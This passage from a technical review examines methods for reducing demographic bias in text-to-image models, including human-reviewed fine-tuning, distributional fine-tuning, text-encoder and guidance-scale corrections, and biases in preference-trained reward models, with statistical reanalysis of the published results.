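| "A person using a wheelchair and a vegetable" | 50% | 0% |
| An aromantic person and a sheep | 100% | 0% |

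They do not give the number of images, and without it the zeros are hard to interpret. If a model fails at a rate *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent images is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result:

95% upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Images without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of this result if the true rate were still 25% |
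| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 53% | 32% |
| 20 | 14% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 3% | practically zero |
| 300 | 1% | practically zero |

The three starting rates are all multiples of 25 percent, which is consistent with four images per prompt, though eight or 20 images could also produce them. With four images, the hippopotamus result would mean very little, because an unchanged model would produce a perfect set about a third of the time.

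The three prompts together give stronger evidence. Even with only four images per prompt, seven of 12 images would have failed before fine-tuning and none of 12 after it. If fine-tuning had made no difference, the probability of a split that uneven would be about 1 in 440. So fine-tuning very probably helped with these prompts, but the remaining failure rate could be well above zero. The text describes the rate after fine-tuning as "approximately zero".

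The third prompt also refers to an "aromatic" (pleasant-smelling) person in the results table, but to an "aromantic" person in the text and an earlier figure. This may be only a misprint in the table, but if someone typed "aromatic" into Emu after fine-tuning and not before, the two percentages are for different prompts.

The table also combines conflation with missing entities, so the fall from 100 percent to zero could mean many fewer demeaning images or mostly fewer incomplete ones.

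### Other associations

The test prompts closely resemble the short prompts used in training. If Emu trained on "A woman shown next to a hippopotamus", success with "A woman with a hippopotamus" shows that it learned that pair, but not that it would now keep a woman distinct from a whale, or a man distinct from a pig. Epstein and colleagues also tried the method on other associations. They report that it reduced the rates, but that "the effectiveness varies across different related concepts". They neither name these associations nor give figures.

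All three published cases involve conflation, which belongs to categories 1 and 2 of the taxonomy. The method may be harder to apply to category 3, negative concepts, and category 4, distance from the norm. An annotator can see in a single image that a woman has a hippopotamus's ears, but a picture of a Latino man as a janitor may be respectful on its own. The association appears only when the model draws Latino men as janitors far more often than other men, so reviewers who judge one image at a time could approve every picture in such a set. They would also need a rule about the mix of images in the whole set, which Epstein and colleagues do not describe.

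Reviewers could more easily reject an openly demeaning image, such as a portrait of a Muslim man to which the model added a gun. They would still have to agree on what counts as demeaning, and the published annotation questions include no guidance on this.

### The claim about a trade-off

Epstein and colleagues conclude that mitigation "need not be a tradeoff, but rather an enhancement". A single model with fewer problematic associations and equally good images would be enough to support this claim, but they report no measurement of image quality before and after fine-tuning. They show attractive training images and a few attractive results, but readers can't tell how typical these are.

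In the sticker project, Sinha and colleagues trained a small version of Emu on 21 million sticker-like images. They then fine-tuned it on generated stickers that had passed human review, and finally on 4,235 generated stickers that design experts had chosen for their style. To measure how well the model's images matched the prompts, they used 300 difficult prompts with ten images each.

| Stage | Images that fit the prompt | Variety (higher is better) | Distance from the target style (lower is better) |
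| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After the 21 million images | 82.4% | 0.696 | 797 |
| After the reviewed stickers | 91.1% | 0.570 | 374 |
| After the experts' stickers | 85.3% | 0.466 | 301 |

Training on the stickers the experts chose improved the style but undid more than half of the gain in fit with the prompt. Variety fell at both stages. Sinha and colleagues reduced this tradeoff by training on both sets of stickers at once. They used the reviewed stickers for the noisiest tenth of the denoising process, where the content takes shape, and the experts' stickers for the rest. Fit with the prompt rose to 88.3 percent and variety to 0.541, but both remained lower than after training on the reviewed stickers alone.

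T-HITL might avoid some of this conflict because every image has to meet both standards, whereas the sticker project used one set of images for content and another for style. But meeting both standards doesn't ensure variety, and 20 polished images are likely to vary less than 200 ordinary ones.

To find out what the second review adds, a team could fine-tune one copy of Emu on 20 unreviewed images, another on 20 that had passed only the first review, and a third on 20 that had passed both. The sets should be the same size because otherwise the second copy would have ten times as much data as the third. If these two copies made equally attractive images, the second review would be a waste of money. Epstein and colleagues report no such comparison.

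The team would also have to decide in advance how much loss of quality it would accept. Suppose it requires the tuned model to win at least 45 percent of side-by-side comparisons with the original, not counting ties. If the two models were equally good, the team would need about 620 comparisons to have an 80 percent chance of ruling out a win rate below 45 percent. Dai and colleagues compared images for 3,700 prompts, so Meta could have run a test of this size. The prompts should cover ordinary subjects such as landscapes, food and portraits, because fine-tuning on a few images can make the model worse at unrelated subjects.

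Smith and colleagues recommend testing how much every mitigation reduces bias relative to a stated target, and also testing image quality, fit with the prompt, performance on new concepts, and side effects. Epstein and colleagues have partial evidence on bias reduction and prompt fit, only a general remark on new concepts, and no measurements of image quality or side effects.

Fine-tuning could make Emu worse at drawing hybrids that users want, such as a mermaid, a centaur or a child in a hippopotamus costume. A model trained to separate people from animals might fail to combine them or leave something out. Fine-tuning could also change which people appear. If most women in the final training set were young and light-skinned, Emu might draw women that way more often, even when the prompt doesn't mention a hippopotamus. A team could check for both side effects with a few hundred images.

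### Use at Meta and later work

Meta has described a similar process for its products without using the name T-HITL. In a September 2023 guide, Meta says that people annotated generated images for "visual quality, safety, and potential bias", and that it then fine-tuned its image models with the results. The guide gives no pass rates or measurements. Meta also acknowledges that a request for a pen and a pencil might return two pens or two pencils. T-HITL's first review rejects images with this kind of missing entity.

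Meta's public image generator still made errors in depicting people soon after the T-HITL paper appeared on February 28, 2024. Two days later, Axios' *Meta AI creates ahistorical images, like Google Gemini* (2024) reported that the company's Imagine tool made the same kind of historical errors as Gemini. That spring, VentureBeat relayed an account by Mia Sato of The Verge, who had tried dozens of times to get a picture of an Asian man with a white woman. The tool produced the requested couple only once and repeatedly drew two Asian people instead.

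Neither case is evidence against T-HITL, since Meta has not said that Imagine used it. The historical errors are a different problem, which Axios attributed to overcorrection for bias. But the mixed couple is close to what the method is meant to handle, because the prompt names two people and one of them is missing from the image. Reviewers would have easily caught the fault if the list had included that pair.

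There appears to be no published replication of T-HITL, and Smith and colleagues' survey of mitigation methods does not cite it. One reason may be the work involved, since every new pair needs its own instructions, images and reviews. Epstein and colleagues expect the instructions to be hard to expand and maintain. They also report that an academic roundtable advised having experts with local knowledge help identify associations in other countries. Covering every pairing of 20 groups with 50 concepts would take 3.6 million judgements at the hypothetical rate of 3,600 per pair. The total would be much lower if training on a woman and a hippopotamus also helped with a woman and a whale, but Epstein and colleagues published no results on this.

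## Fine-tuning towards a chosen demographic mix

T-HITL's reviewers judge one image at a time, so they can't correct a model that draws men for 80 of every 100 doctors. Shen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, addressed such proportions by training Stable Diffusion 1.5 on whole batches of images. The developer names a target mix, such as equal numbers of men and women, and training changes the model until its images come close to that mix. (Picking the target raises the same questions that Google faced with Gemini.)

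### Assigning targets within a batch

At each training step, the current model generates a batch of images from a prompt such as "a photo of the face of a doctor, a person". Software finds the largest face in each image, and a classifier estimates how likely that face is to be male or female. Each image then receives a target label, chosen so that the labels together match the target mix with the least total change in the classifier's estimates. Training reduces the mismatch between the estimates and the labels, which Shen and colleagues measure with what they call the distributional alignment loss.

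Suppose a batch has ten images, the classifier labels eight of them male, and the target is an even split. In effect, Shen and colleagues' software draws ten labels at random from the target mix many times, and each time gives the "female" labels to the faces that look most female to the classifier. If the faces are ranked from most to least female, the face in position *r* is as likely to receive "female" in a given draw as ten coin tosses are to produce at least *r* heads. This is looser than the simplest rule, which would keep the two women and assign "female" to the three men whose faces look least male. Shen and colleagues use the looser rule because even a perfectly balanced model would produce exactly five women in only about a quarter of such batches.

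| Position, from most to least female | Classifier's label | Chance of a "female" target | Training target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 2 | Female | 99.9%, 98.9% | Female |
| 3, 4 | Male | 94.5%, 82.8% | Female |
| 5, 6 | Male | 62.3%, 37.7% | None |
| 7, 8, 9, 10 | Male | 17.2%, 5.5%, 1.1%, 0.1% | Male |

An image counts towards the loss only if one label has a probability of at least 80 percent. In this batch, training pushes two of the eight men towards "female" and leaves the two in the middle without a target. Later batches continue the push if men still dominate. (The real batches for gender held 24 images.)

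The same picture of a man could get the target "female" in this batch and "male" in one with more women, whereas T-HITL's reviewers would judge it the same way in both. The alignment loss measures only the demographic mix, so it counts a demeaning image of a woman the same as a respectful one. A team that wanted to correct both a skewed mix and demeaning portrayals would need both methods.

### Keeping the rest of the picture

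A model could lower the alignment loss by producing ugly or irrelevant pictures with the right faces in them. To prevent this, Shen and colleagues kept a frozen copy of the original model and had it generate an image from the same starting noise. Training then penalized differences between the two images, as measured by CLIP and DINO, a network trained on images without captions. The penalty applied at full strength when the original image already had the target gender. When the gender had to change, the penalty was a fifth as strong outside the face and one twenty-fifth as strong on the face. A further term penalized the distance between each generated face and the most similar face in a collection of real photographs.

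Training on finished images also required a change to the mathematics. Each image comes from about 20 denoising steps, and each step starts from the output of the one before. The exact gradient, which tells the software how to change the weights, has to follow every effect through all the later steps:

exact gradient = −Σ *A*ₜ *B*ₜ (∂*ε*ₜ/∂*θ*)

adjusted gradient = −Σ (∂*ε*ₜ/∂*θ*)

Here *ε*ₜ is the noise the network predicts at step *t*, *θ* is the network's weights, *A*ₜ is how much the step contributes to the final image, and *B*ₜ is its effect on later steps. *B*ₜ grows exponentially towards the noisy end of the process, so the first few steps dominate the gradient and make it erratic. In a simple test with one fixed target image, the error had not fallen after 1,000 rounds of training with the exact gradient. Shen and colleagues replaced *B*ₜ with the identity and *A*ₜ with 1, which treats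 each step's input as fixed and weights all steps equally. With this approximate gradient, the error fell steadily.

### Results on Stable Diffusion 1.5

Shen and colleagues fine-tuned the text encoder with LoRA, a technique that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. They trained on prompts for 1,000 occupations and tested the model on 50 others. Their bias score is the difference between two groups' shares of the images, averaged over all pairs of groups and then over occupations.

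| Tuned for | Gender gap | Race gap | Fit with prompt (CLIP) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (original model) | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Gender | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Race | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| Both | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.39 |

A gender gap of 0.67 corresponds to a split of about 83 to 17, and a gap of 0.23 to about 61 to 39. With 60 images per occupation, even a perfectly balanced model would have an average gap of about 0.10 by chance. The maximum gap is 1 for gender but 0.5 for race, where a model would have to show only one of the four groups to reach it. The original model's 0.42 for race is therefore closer to the worst possible result than its 0.67 for gender.

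Fine-tuning to correct racial skew alone did not reduce gender skew, and tuning for both at once gave the best scores on each. Developers deciding which attributes to include should know that a model tuned for one attribute could pass a test for that attribute and remain badly skewed on another.

The training took about 48 hours on eight A100 GPUs, or 384 GPU-hours, which is about 0.25% of the GPU time used to train Stable Diffusion 1.1.

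Fine-tuning had a weaker effect on prompts unlike those in training. Shen and colleagues tested the jointly tuned model on 40 prompts taken from LAION captions, such as "A philosopher reading. Oil painting." The model still had a gender gap of 0.32, and its race gap fell only from 0.39 to 0.30. When prompted for a painting of a woman, it drew more Asian women than before but not more Black or Indian women.

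Fine-tuning can also target unequal shares. In another experiment, Shen and colleagues aimed for 75 percent young people and 25 percent old, divided at age 39, while also balancing gender and race. They applied the age target within each combination of gender and race, because otherwise the model could have met it by generating young white women and old Black men. On average, 24.8 percent of the people generated were old.

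### Working on the text encoder alone

Passing every training image back through 20 denoising steps is slow. In *LightFair* (2025), Han, Xu and colleagues avoided this by working directly on the text encoder's output. They found that in CLIP's shared space for words and pictures, "CEO" lies closer to the average picture of a man and "nurse" closer to the average picture of a woman. Across 80 occupations, a larger gap between the two distances went with a larger gender skew in the generated images. The image network then amplified the skew.

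LightFair tunes the encoder until the text for an occupation is equally far from the average picture of each group. A second loss term keeps images of different groups equally close to their own prompts, and a third stops the text from drifting away from the pictures. Before computing the averages, LightFair highlights the part of each picture that matches the main word in the prompt, so that objects such as desks and doors don't influence them.

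Han and colleagues prove that equal distances give equal shares, but only under simplifying assumptions, including that probability falls with distance along a bell curve. In practice, the shares moved closer together without becoming equal. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the gender gap fell from 0.73 to 0.30 and the race gap from 0.54 to 0.18. On version 2.1, the gender gap fell from 0.85 to 0.33, but the race gap fell only from 0.63 to 0.40.

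The original encoder guides the first quarter of the denoising, where the general scene takes shape, and the tuned encoder guides the rest. If the tuned encoder started earlier, stray objects appeared in some pictures, and if it started much later, the person's gender was already settled and the correction had little effect. This timing may not suit other models. In the models Chakraborty and colleagues tested, gender became recognizable before the point where LightFair's correction begins.

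Fine-tuning did not noticeably lower the quality scores. For gender on version 1.5, an automatic aesthetic score rose from 4.78 to 4.79, and the CLIP score, which measures fit with the prompt, rose from 29.31 to 30.57. Each round of training took 2.4 seconds, compared with 14.4 for Shen and colleagues' method on the same hardware.

The main weakness is the narrow range of the tests. The main results cover six occupations: doctor, CEO, taxi driver, nurse, artist and teacher. A second test used 30 freer captions, such as "A taxi driver from Crimea", but these named the same six jobs, and the gender gap fell only from 0.61 to 0.48. Han and colleagues also tested a version of Stable Diffusion that is closer in design to current models, with a transformer in place of the older image network. Its gender gap barely fell, from 0.33 to 0.29.

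### When the user changes the guidance scale

Developers usually tune and test a model at one guidance scale, but users can choose a different one. Shen and colleagues balanced a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 at a scale of 7.5. Kim and colleagues then ran that version at five scales from 2.5 to 12.5 and found that the share of women among the images for an occupation varied by 19.3 percentage points on average.

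Their explanation splits the total bias in two:

total bias = bias at the reference scale + change caused by moving away from that scale

Fine-tuning corrects the first part but not the second, which comes from the gender skew in the unconditional predictions that the guidance formula subtracts. StayFair, a method by Kim and colleagues, replaces the blank prompt with one shifted towards "male" or "female". For each occupation, it searches for the shift size at which the lowest and highest guidance scales produce about the same mix. On the fine-tuned model, StayFair cut the variation from 19.3 to 9.4 points.

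More fine-tuning worked less well. When Kim and colleagues repeated the training with randomly chosen scales, the variation fell to 12.0 points, but the average distance from an even split rose from 14.1 to 16.5 points. Training a separate model for each of the five scales left 17.9 points of variation, because each model missed the target in a different direction.

On FLUX.2, a much newer model that nobody had balanced beforehand, StayFair reduced the variation from 15.9 to 8.4 points, and the CLIP score stayed at about 28.2. The mix was more stable but still very skewed. At the worst scale, the average occupation was 36 points from an even split, or about 86 people of one gender in every 100.

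The search needs many images for each new prompt. A quicker version generates ten images and looks up a suitable shift in a table. On Stable Diffusion 3, the average distance from an even split was 38.8 points originally, 35.8 with the quicker version and 34.4 with the full search.

### Steering without retraining the generator

d'Audiffret, Vladimirova and Franceschi (2026), in *Debias Anything*, leave the image model's weights alone and steer each batch while it forms. They train a small network, once per image model, to read the model's internal activity and predict where the finished picture will lie in a space shared by images and text. A user then describes the groups in ordinary sentences, such as "a photo of a young person" and "a photo of an old person". At every denoising step, the software assigns each image in the batch to a group, filling fixed quotas with as little change as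 possible, and nudges it in that direction.

The assignment resembles the one in Shen and colleagues' training, but it happens each time someone generates a batch. The user can therefore change the target without retraining, or name an attribute that no dataset has labels for, such as red hair. But quotas apply to a batch, so they can't balance the results for someone who asks for a single picture. They also don't account for historical fact, so with an equal gender target, a prompt for a pope would yield half women if the steering worked. FairImagen, another correction without retraining, made this kind of error more common.

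On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the distance between the actual and target mixes fell from 0.564 to 0.200 for gender, from 0.752 to 0.206 for age and from 0.558 to 0.195 for race. Some other methods came closer to the target on one attribute, but none scored below 0.21 on all three. FID, where lower is better, improved slightly in each case. d'Audiffret and colleagues note that the method can only steer the model towards pictures it can make, and that male nurses remained hard to generate.

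### Which figures can be compared

The table gives each method's main gender result. An arrow runs from the uncorrected model to the corrected one.

| Method | Base model | Fairness measure | Quality measure | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shen and colleagues | SD 1.5 | Gap between shares: 0.67 → 0.23 | CLIP prompt fit: 0.39 → 0.39 | 384 GPU-hours |
| *LightFair* | SD 1.5 | Gap between shares: 0.73 → 0.30 | Aesthetic score: 4.78 → 4.79 | 2.4 seconds per training round |
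| Kim and colleagues | FLUX.2 | Variation across scales: 15.9 → 8.4 points | CLIP prompt fit: 28.18 → 28.17 | No retraining, but a search for each prompt |
| d'Audiffret and colleagues | SD 1.5 | Distance from target: 0.564 → 0.200 | FID: 120.1 → 113.8 | One small network per image model, plus steering at each step |

The first two rows use the same formula and base model, but their scores are not directly comparable because the two teams used different occupations, prompt wordings and classifiers. When Han and colleagues ran Shen and colleagues' method in their own test, it scored 0.38 instead of 0.23, which is worse than LightFair's 0.30.

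The formula's maximum for race differs between the two studies because Shen and colleagues used four groups, which gives 0.5, while Han and colleagues used three, which gives 0.67. Kim and colleagues also report distance from an even split, which for two groups is half the gap between their shares. Their figure of 14.1 points for Shen and colleagues' tuned model would therefore correspond to a gap of about 0.28, reasonably close to the 0.23 that Shen and colleagues measured.

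Image quality scores are harder to compare across studies. Unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.5 has an FID of 275 in one study and 120 in another, because the score depends on the reference photographs, the prompts and the number of images. Both studies used balanced reference sets, so a more equal demographic mix can improve FID even if the individual pictures are no better.

### How corrections damage images

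The most visible damage from fine-tuning is to faces. Shen and colleagues compared tuning different parts of the model to reduce gender imbalance. Tuning the image network gave a gender gap of 0.22, about the same as tuning the text encoder, and kept the pictures closer to the originals, with a CLIP similarity of 0.90 instead of 0.77. But some of its faces had damaged skin texture, and the classifier assigned some of them a gender that the lead author did not see. Training against a classifier rewards anything that changes its output, including pixel patterns that mean nothing to a person. Shen and colleagues recommend tuning the text encoder, or training five artificial words to place before the prompt, which reduced the gap to 0.24.

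Corrections can also change attributes they don't target. When Shen and colleagues balanced gender and race, the share of older people fell from 20.2 to 14.7 percent until they added age as a target. In d'Audiffret and colleagues' tests on faces, changing how many people wore glasses also changed how many were women. Clothing and hairstyle are a harder case because they partly determine how viewers perceive gender. Changing them may be necessary, but it lowers a picture's similarity score against the original, just as a needless change of background does. This is one reason methods that alter little can score well on similarity but poorly on fairness. In Shen and colleagues' comparison, one such method, Concept Algebra, had a similarity of 0.84 but left a gender gap of 0.47.

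The CLIP scores suggest that the tuned models follow prompts as well as before, though the scores are averaged over many easy prompts. The lead author inspected images for 19 prompts written by real users and found that the tuned model drew the rapper Snoop Dogg less recognizably and made some cartoons noisier. When Shen and colleagues tuned a version for occupations, sports and personal descriptions together, more of the people it drew seemed to have a blend of male and female features.

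A correction can also balance the groups while making the members of each group more alike. On a model that generates only faces, d'Audiffret and colleagues found that steering towards an equal gender mix turned every face in an example set forward and centred it. They added a second force that pushes images away from the model's most typical results. One woman in the example then looked older, and one man turned his head and gained a moustache. The second force did not undo the correction on a small face model, where it reduced the distance to the gender target from 0.031 to 0.006.

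### Whether fairness has to cost quality

Methods that reach a similar demographic balance can differ widely in their effect on image quality. In a comparison on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that d'Audiffret and colleagues compiled from earlier papers, Shen and colleagues' method reached a distance of 0.050 from the gender target, and its FID worsened from 120.1 to 161.5. DiffLens, which uses labelled images to find and edit the features that carry an attribute inside the network, reached 0.046, and its FID improved to 112.8. The large loss of quality with Shen and colleagues' method was therefore due to the method rather than to balancing itself.

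Applying a single method more strongly can still reduce quality. d'Audiffret and colleagues ran their method at two strengths on the face model, without the extra push for variety.

| Attribute | Original distance from target | Milder setting: distance, FID | Stronger setting: distance, FID |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gender | 0.257 | 0.057, 50.7 | 0.008, 50.7 |
| Race | 0.606 | 0.159, 54.2 | 0.008, 58.2 |
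| Glasses | 0.666 | 0.183, 45.4 | 0.065, 59.8 |

The stronger setting did not reduce image quality for gender, where the model was already fairly balanced, but reduced it a great deal for glasses, where the model started furthest from the target. These are single runs, but the pattern makes sense, because a model trained on few examples of something draws it less well, and a correction that makes it appear more often produces more of these weaker images. In such cases, adding good training images of the rare combination, as T-HITL does for people and animals, might help more than strengthening the correction.

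Han and colleagues asked 30 people to rate images on a five-point scale. For quality, the raters gave Shen and colleagues' model 3.6 and the original Stable Diffusion 3.3, although the automatic aesthetic score in the same paper had fallen from 4.78 for the original to 4.38 for their model. LightFair received 4.0, the same as a competing method. The raters agreed only slightly more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.16), and they also rated fairness, so their opinions of fairness and quality may have influenced each other. The ratings don't establish a firm ranking, but they also don't show the loss of quality that the automatic score measured.

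### What averages leave out

A developer who checks only how well images fit the prompt can miss a drop in aesthetic score. Shen and colleagues found no change in prompt fit, and it barely changed in Han and colleagues' rerun, at 29.34 compared with 29.31. But the aesthetic score in that rerun dropped by 0.40.

A small number of bad pictures can also go unnoticed because they barely change the average aesthetic score. If 5 images in 100 have a ruined face and each loses a full point, the average falls by 0.05, which is less than the difference of about 0.08 between repeated runs of the original model.

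Averages over occupations can also make a model look more or less fair than it does to any one user. In Shen and colleagues' test with captions from the web, the gender gap for "A chef in a white coat leans on a table" fell from 0.84 to 0.03, while the gap for "portrait of a flamenco dancer" fell only from 0.76 to 0.59. In the age results before fine-tuning, 20 percent of the people generated were old, close to the 25 percent target, but the model drew every senator as old and almost nobody as old in many other jobs. Fine-tuning moved the average by less than five points but reduced the spread between occupations by about two-thirds.

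A model could draw equal numbers of men and women and still draw one group worse, so quality is worth checking too. Han and colleagues measured how much better one gender's pictures fitted their prompts than the other's. The difference was 1.90 points in the original model, 2.31 after Shen and colleagues' tuning and 0.99 with LightFair. The rise to 2.31 is small compared with the variation between runs, so it may be chance.

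### Groups that the classifiers can't separate

All of these results depend on software that sorts faces into a few groups. Shen and colleagues used two genders, and they say their method does not improve depictions of non-binary people or people of mixed race. They trained separate classifiers for the evaluation, which makes it less likely that the model had just learned the quirks of a single classifier. d'Audiffret and colleagues steer without labelled faces, but the encoder that processes their sentences is also biased, and they still used classifiers to count the results.

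The race categories were even coarser. Shen and colleagues started with the seven in FairFace, a dataset of labelled faces, but merged them into four because their classifiers could not reliably tell some of them apart: Black, Asian, Indian, and a combined group of White, Middle Eastern and Latino people. With equal targets, the combined group gets a quarter of the images, and a model could score perfectly even if everyone in that quarter were white. Han and colleagues used only White, Black and Asian. Neither method therefore has a separate target for Middle Eastern people, the group with the strongest link to crime words in LAION-400M.

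## Reward models trained on human preferences

Kim and colleagues checked the quality of their corrected images with PickScore, a reward model. Developers also use such scores to choose and filter images and to train models. If the scores favour some groups of people, a change in who appears in the images can look like a gain in quality.

### From choices to a score

PickScore was trained on choices by people making pictures for their own purposes. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023, *Pick-a-Pic*) collected these choices through a web app, whose users they recruited through sites such as Reddit and Discord. A user typed a prompt, saw two images, and picked one or declared a tie. The app then replaced the rejected image with a new one, and the user chose again. The training set contained 583,747 choices by 4,375 users.

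Kirstain and colleagues trained a CLIP model further on these choices. The result gives each image a score *s* for a prompt, and the difference between two scores sets the predicted chance that a user prefers image 1:

P(image 1 preferred) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(*s*₂ − *s*₁))

Two images with equal scores each have a predicted 50 percent chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring image's chance to 73 percent. Training moves these predictions toward the users' actual choices, counting a tie as 50 percent for each image. On new prompts, PickScore reached 70.5 percent accuracy, compared with 56.8 percent for random guessing, on a measure that gives partial credit for ties. The researchers' friends and colleagues, who didn't know what the user had wanted, reached 68 percent.

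The formula does not account for why a user chose an image. If users picked a picture of a man over an equally good picture of a woman 60 percent of the time, training would make the reward model score the picture of the man about 0.4 points higher, which is the natural logarithm of 60 ÷ 40.

A small gap like this has a larger effect when a developer generates many images and keeps only the one with the highest score. Suppose that half of the images show men and half show women, that scores within each gender follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that images of men score 0.4 points higher on average. Men would then appear in 56 percent of the images kept if the developer chooses the best of two, 65 percent with the best of ten, and 73 percent with the best of a hundred.

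Developers use reward models to select generated images, and human raters preferred PickScore's selections to the model's ordinary output in 71.4 percent of comparisons. Developers also filter training data by discarding images that score below a threshold. To evaluate models, researchers average each model's scores over many images and rank the models by the result. PickScore's ranking of nine models had a correlation of 0.917 with human rankings, while FID's had a correlation of −0.900. FID's correlation was negative partly because it penalizes the vivid images that a high guidance scale produces, which people like.

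Kirstain and colleagues found that users usually preferred images made at a guidance scale of 9 to images made at 3, and Kim and colleagues found that a higher scale makes the majority gender more dominant in images of many occupations. A developer who chooses the scale that users prefer could therefore worsen the gender skew even if no user cared about gender.

Fine-tuning on human preferences is also common. By August 2026, at least ten of the 18 models on a prominent leaderboard of openly available image models had received some training of this kind, according to *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026).

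### What the annotators were asked

Two other reward models, HPS (short for Human Preference Score) and ImageReward, learned from different instructions.

| Reward model | Task | Basis for the choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PickScore | Choose between two images for one's own prompt | Personal preference |
| HPS | Rank a group of images for someone else's prompt | Aesthetic appeal, image quality and fit with the prompt |
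| ImageReward | Rate each image, then rank the group | Fit with the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness |

Pick-a-Pic's instruction to annotators was "Click the image you personally prefer", as Mannering and colleagues quote it. HPS's annotators had to weigh several qualities, and *Bias at the End of the Score* reports that image quality took precedence over fit with the prompt. A language model also edited the HPS prompts to remove bias. The editing changes only the wording of the prompts, so an annotator who sees four pictures for "a doctor" can still prefer one that shows a man.

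*ImageReward* (2023), which introduced the third model, describes a more structured annotation process that produced 136,892 compared pairs from 8,878 prompts. Annotators followed written rules for resolving conflicts between the criteria. They could use the harmlessness rating to mark down a demeaning picture, but an annotator who always ranked White doctors first would break no rule, because each of those pictures is harmless on its own.

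### Optimizing the noise for a higher score

To find out what a reward model favours, researchers can let software pursue a high score and watch how the picture changes. *Bias at the End of the Score*, from April 2026, does this with a method called ReNO, which leaves the generator's weights alone and searches for better starting noise:

*ε*\* = the *ε* that maximizes *R*(*G*(*ε*, *p*), *p*)

Here *ε* is the noise, *p* the prompt, *G* the generator and *R* the reward model. In each of 100 rounds, the software shifts the noise slightly in the direction that raises the score, and an extra term limits how far the noise can drift. The test used three models that generate an image in a single step.

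Some prompts named the person's gender, as in "full body photo of a female eating a pizza", but none asked for nudity or sexual content. A classifier sorted the images before and after optimization into four levels of sexual content. Optimizing with PickScore raised the share of images above the lowest level by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The proportion of the visible body that was bare skin also rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men, and some of the women ended up undressed.

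Pick-a-Pic's data is a likely cause. Kirstain and colleagues banned users who made sexual images and blocked a list of phrases, but they acknowledge that some such images remained. If users often preferred them, PickScore would have learned to reward bare skin. The experiment doesn't test this explanation. The classifier may also flag women's bodies more readily than men's, though the skin measurements agree with its results.

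Other prompts named only a job and a setting, such as "photo of a doctor working in a hospital". The researchers started with noise that made the generator draw a person of a chosen race and gender, optimized that noise, and labelled the person again. As a baseline, they also optimized for a simple formula based on fine detail that uses no training data. White people appeared in 62 percent of the 1,800 starting images. The last column below is calculated from the transition rates that *Bias at the End of the Score* gives for each group.

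| Score being maximized | Non-White people relabelled White (average of three groups) | White share of all images afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HPS | 89.2% | 95% |
| ImageReward | 76.1% | 90% |
| CLIP | 36.2% | 67% |
| PickScore | 21% | 54% |
| Baseline formula | 20% | 61% |

In the baseline, which used no learned preference, about a fifth of the Asian, Black and Latino people became White, perhaps because the noise that produced them was unusual and any disturbance returned the generator to its usual output. Roughly half of CLIP's 36.2 percent could have the same cause. PickScore, the model that most sexualized women, had the smallest whitening effect. Its rate was close to the baseline's, and it also turned 16 percent of the White people Black, so its final set was less White than the one it started with.

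The effect for HPS and ImageReward is far too large for disturbance to explain. When the researchers searched for noise that lowered the HPS score, about 25 percent of non-White people in the images became White, compared with 89.2 percent when they searched for noise that raised it.

The race labels come from CLIP, as they did in Bianchi and colleagues' audit. HPS and PickScore are modified CLIP models, so optimizing for their scores could change image features that CLIP uses to label race but a person would not. A check by human viewers would show how much this matters.

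The experiment also changed the noise rather than the model's weights. Its results therefore apply directly to services that improve an image when a user requests it, but only indirectly to models fine-tuned on the same score. Fine-tuning optimizes the score across thousands of prompts, and developers usually stop before the images degrade.

### The same job with a different face

The second half of *Bias at the End of the Score* leaves the generator out and examines the scores directly. The researchers took sets of images that differ mainly in the person's race or gender and scored each image against the same prompt. They then fitted this equation for every prompt:

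score ≈ *β*₀ + *β*₁ × race + *β*₂ × gender + *β*₃ × (race × gender)

If a reward model judged only image quality and fit with the prompt, *β*₁, *β*₂ and *β*₃ would be close to zero, but they were not, especially for prompts that named an occupation. On average across the reward models, these made up 27.4 of the 30 prompts with the largest gender gaps.

The researchers plotted *β*₂, the average score for women minus the average score for men, against women's share of each occupation in US statistics. Reward models tended to score men's faces higher for male-dominated jobs and women's faces higher for female-dominated jobs. However, men also scored higher in a substantial number of mostly female jobs, while women did not score higher in mostly male jobs.

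Such a model would treat a male face as part of what makes a picture fit the word "pilot". Optimizing for its score would then make generated pilots more likely to be men, just as it would make them more likely to wear uniforms. The gaps were smaller when the images showed clothing and a workplace, probably because the scene already established the job and the face mattered less.

Race followed a different pattern. HPS and ImageReward ranked White people highest and Asian people lowest even for negative words such as "dishonest", so the ranking did not depend on the word being positive. VQAScore, a reward model that estimates whether an image shows what the prompt describes, came closer to stereotyping because it ranked White people highest for positive words and much lower for negative ones.

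The images are not perfectly matched, since earrings, facial hair and backgrounds sometimes differ too. These differences are a less plausible explanation for the link with workforce shares, because a difference in earrings should not raise women's scores for "nurse" and lower them for "pilot".

A more accurate reward model might not reduce stereotyping. If annotators prefer stereotypical pictures, as people rating image search results did, a model that predicts their choices perfectly will score those pictures higher.

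### Attractive faces

Mannering and colleagues looked for a preference that annotators might not notice in themselves. They told participants that they would rank computer-generated faces, but half the faces were real photographs of celebrities. Each participant ranked 20 sets of four faces by either "image fidelity/quality" or their own aesthetic preference, and rated every face for attractiveness from 0 to 100. The researchers kept 47 participants in their analysis.

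The main analysis compares only the two real photographs in each set, which should be equally realistic. Participants tended to give the higher rank to the photograph they found more attractive, whether they were told to judge fidelity (*p* = 0.0018) or aesthetics (*p* = 0.0006). The effect was smaller for fidelity (*p* = 0.028 for the difference). Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so some may have rated a face as attractive because they had just ranked it first.

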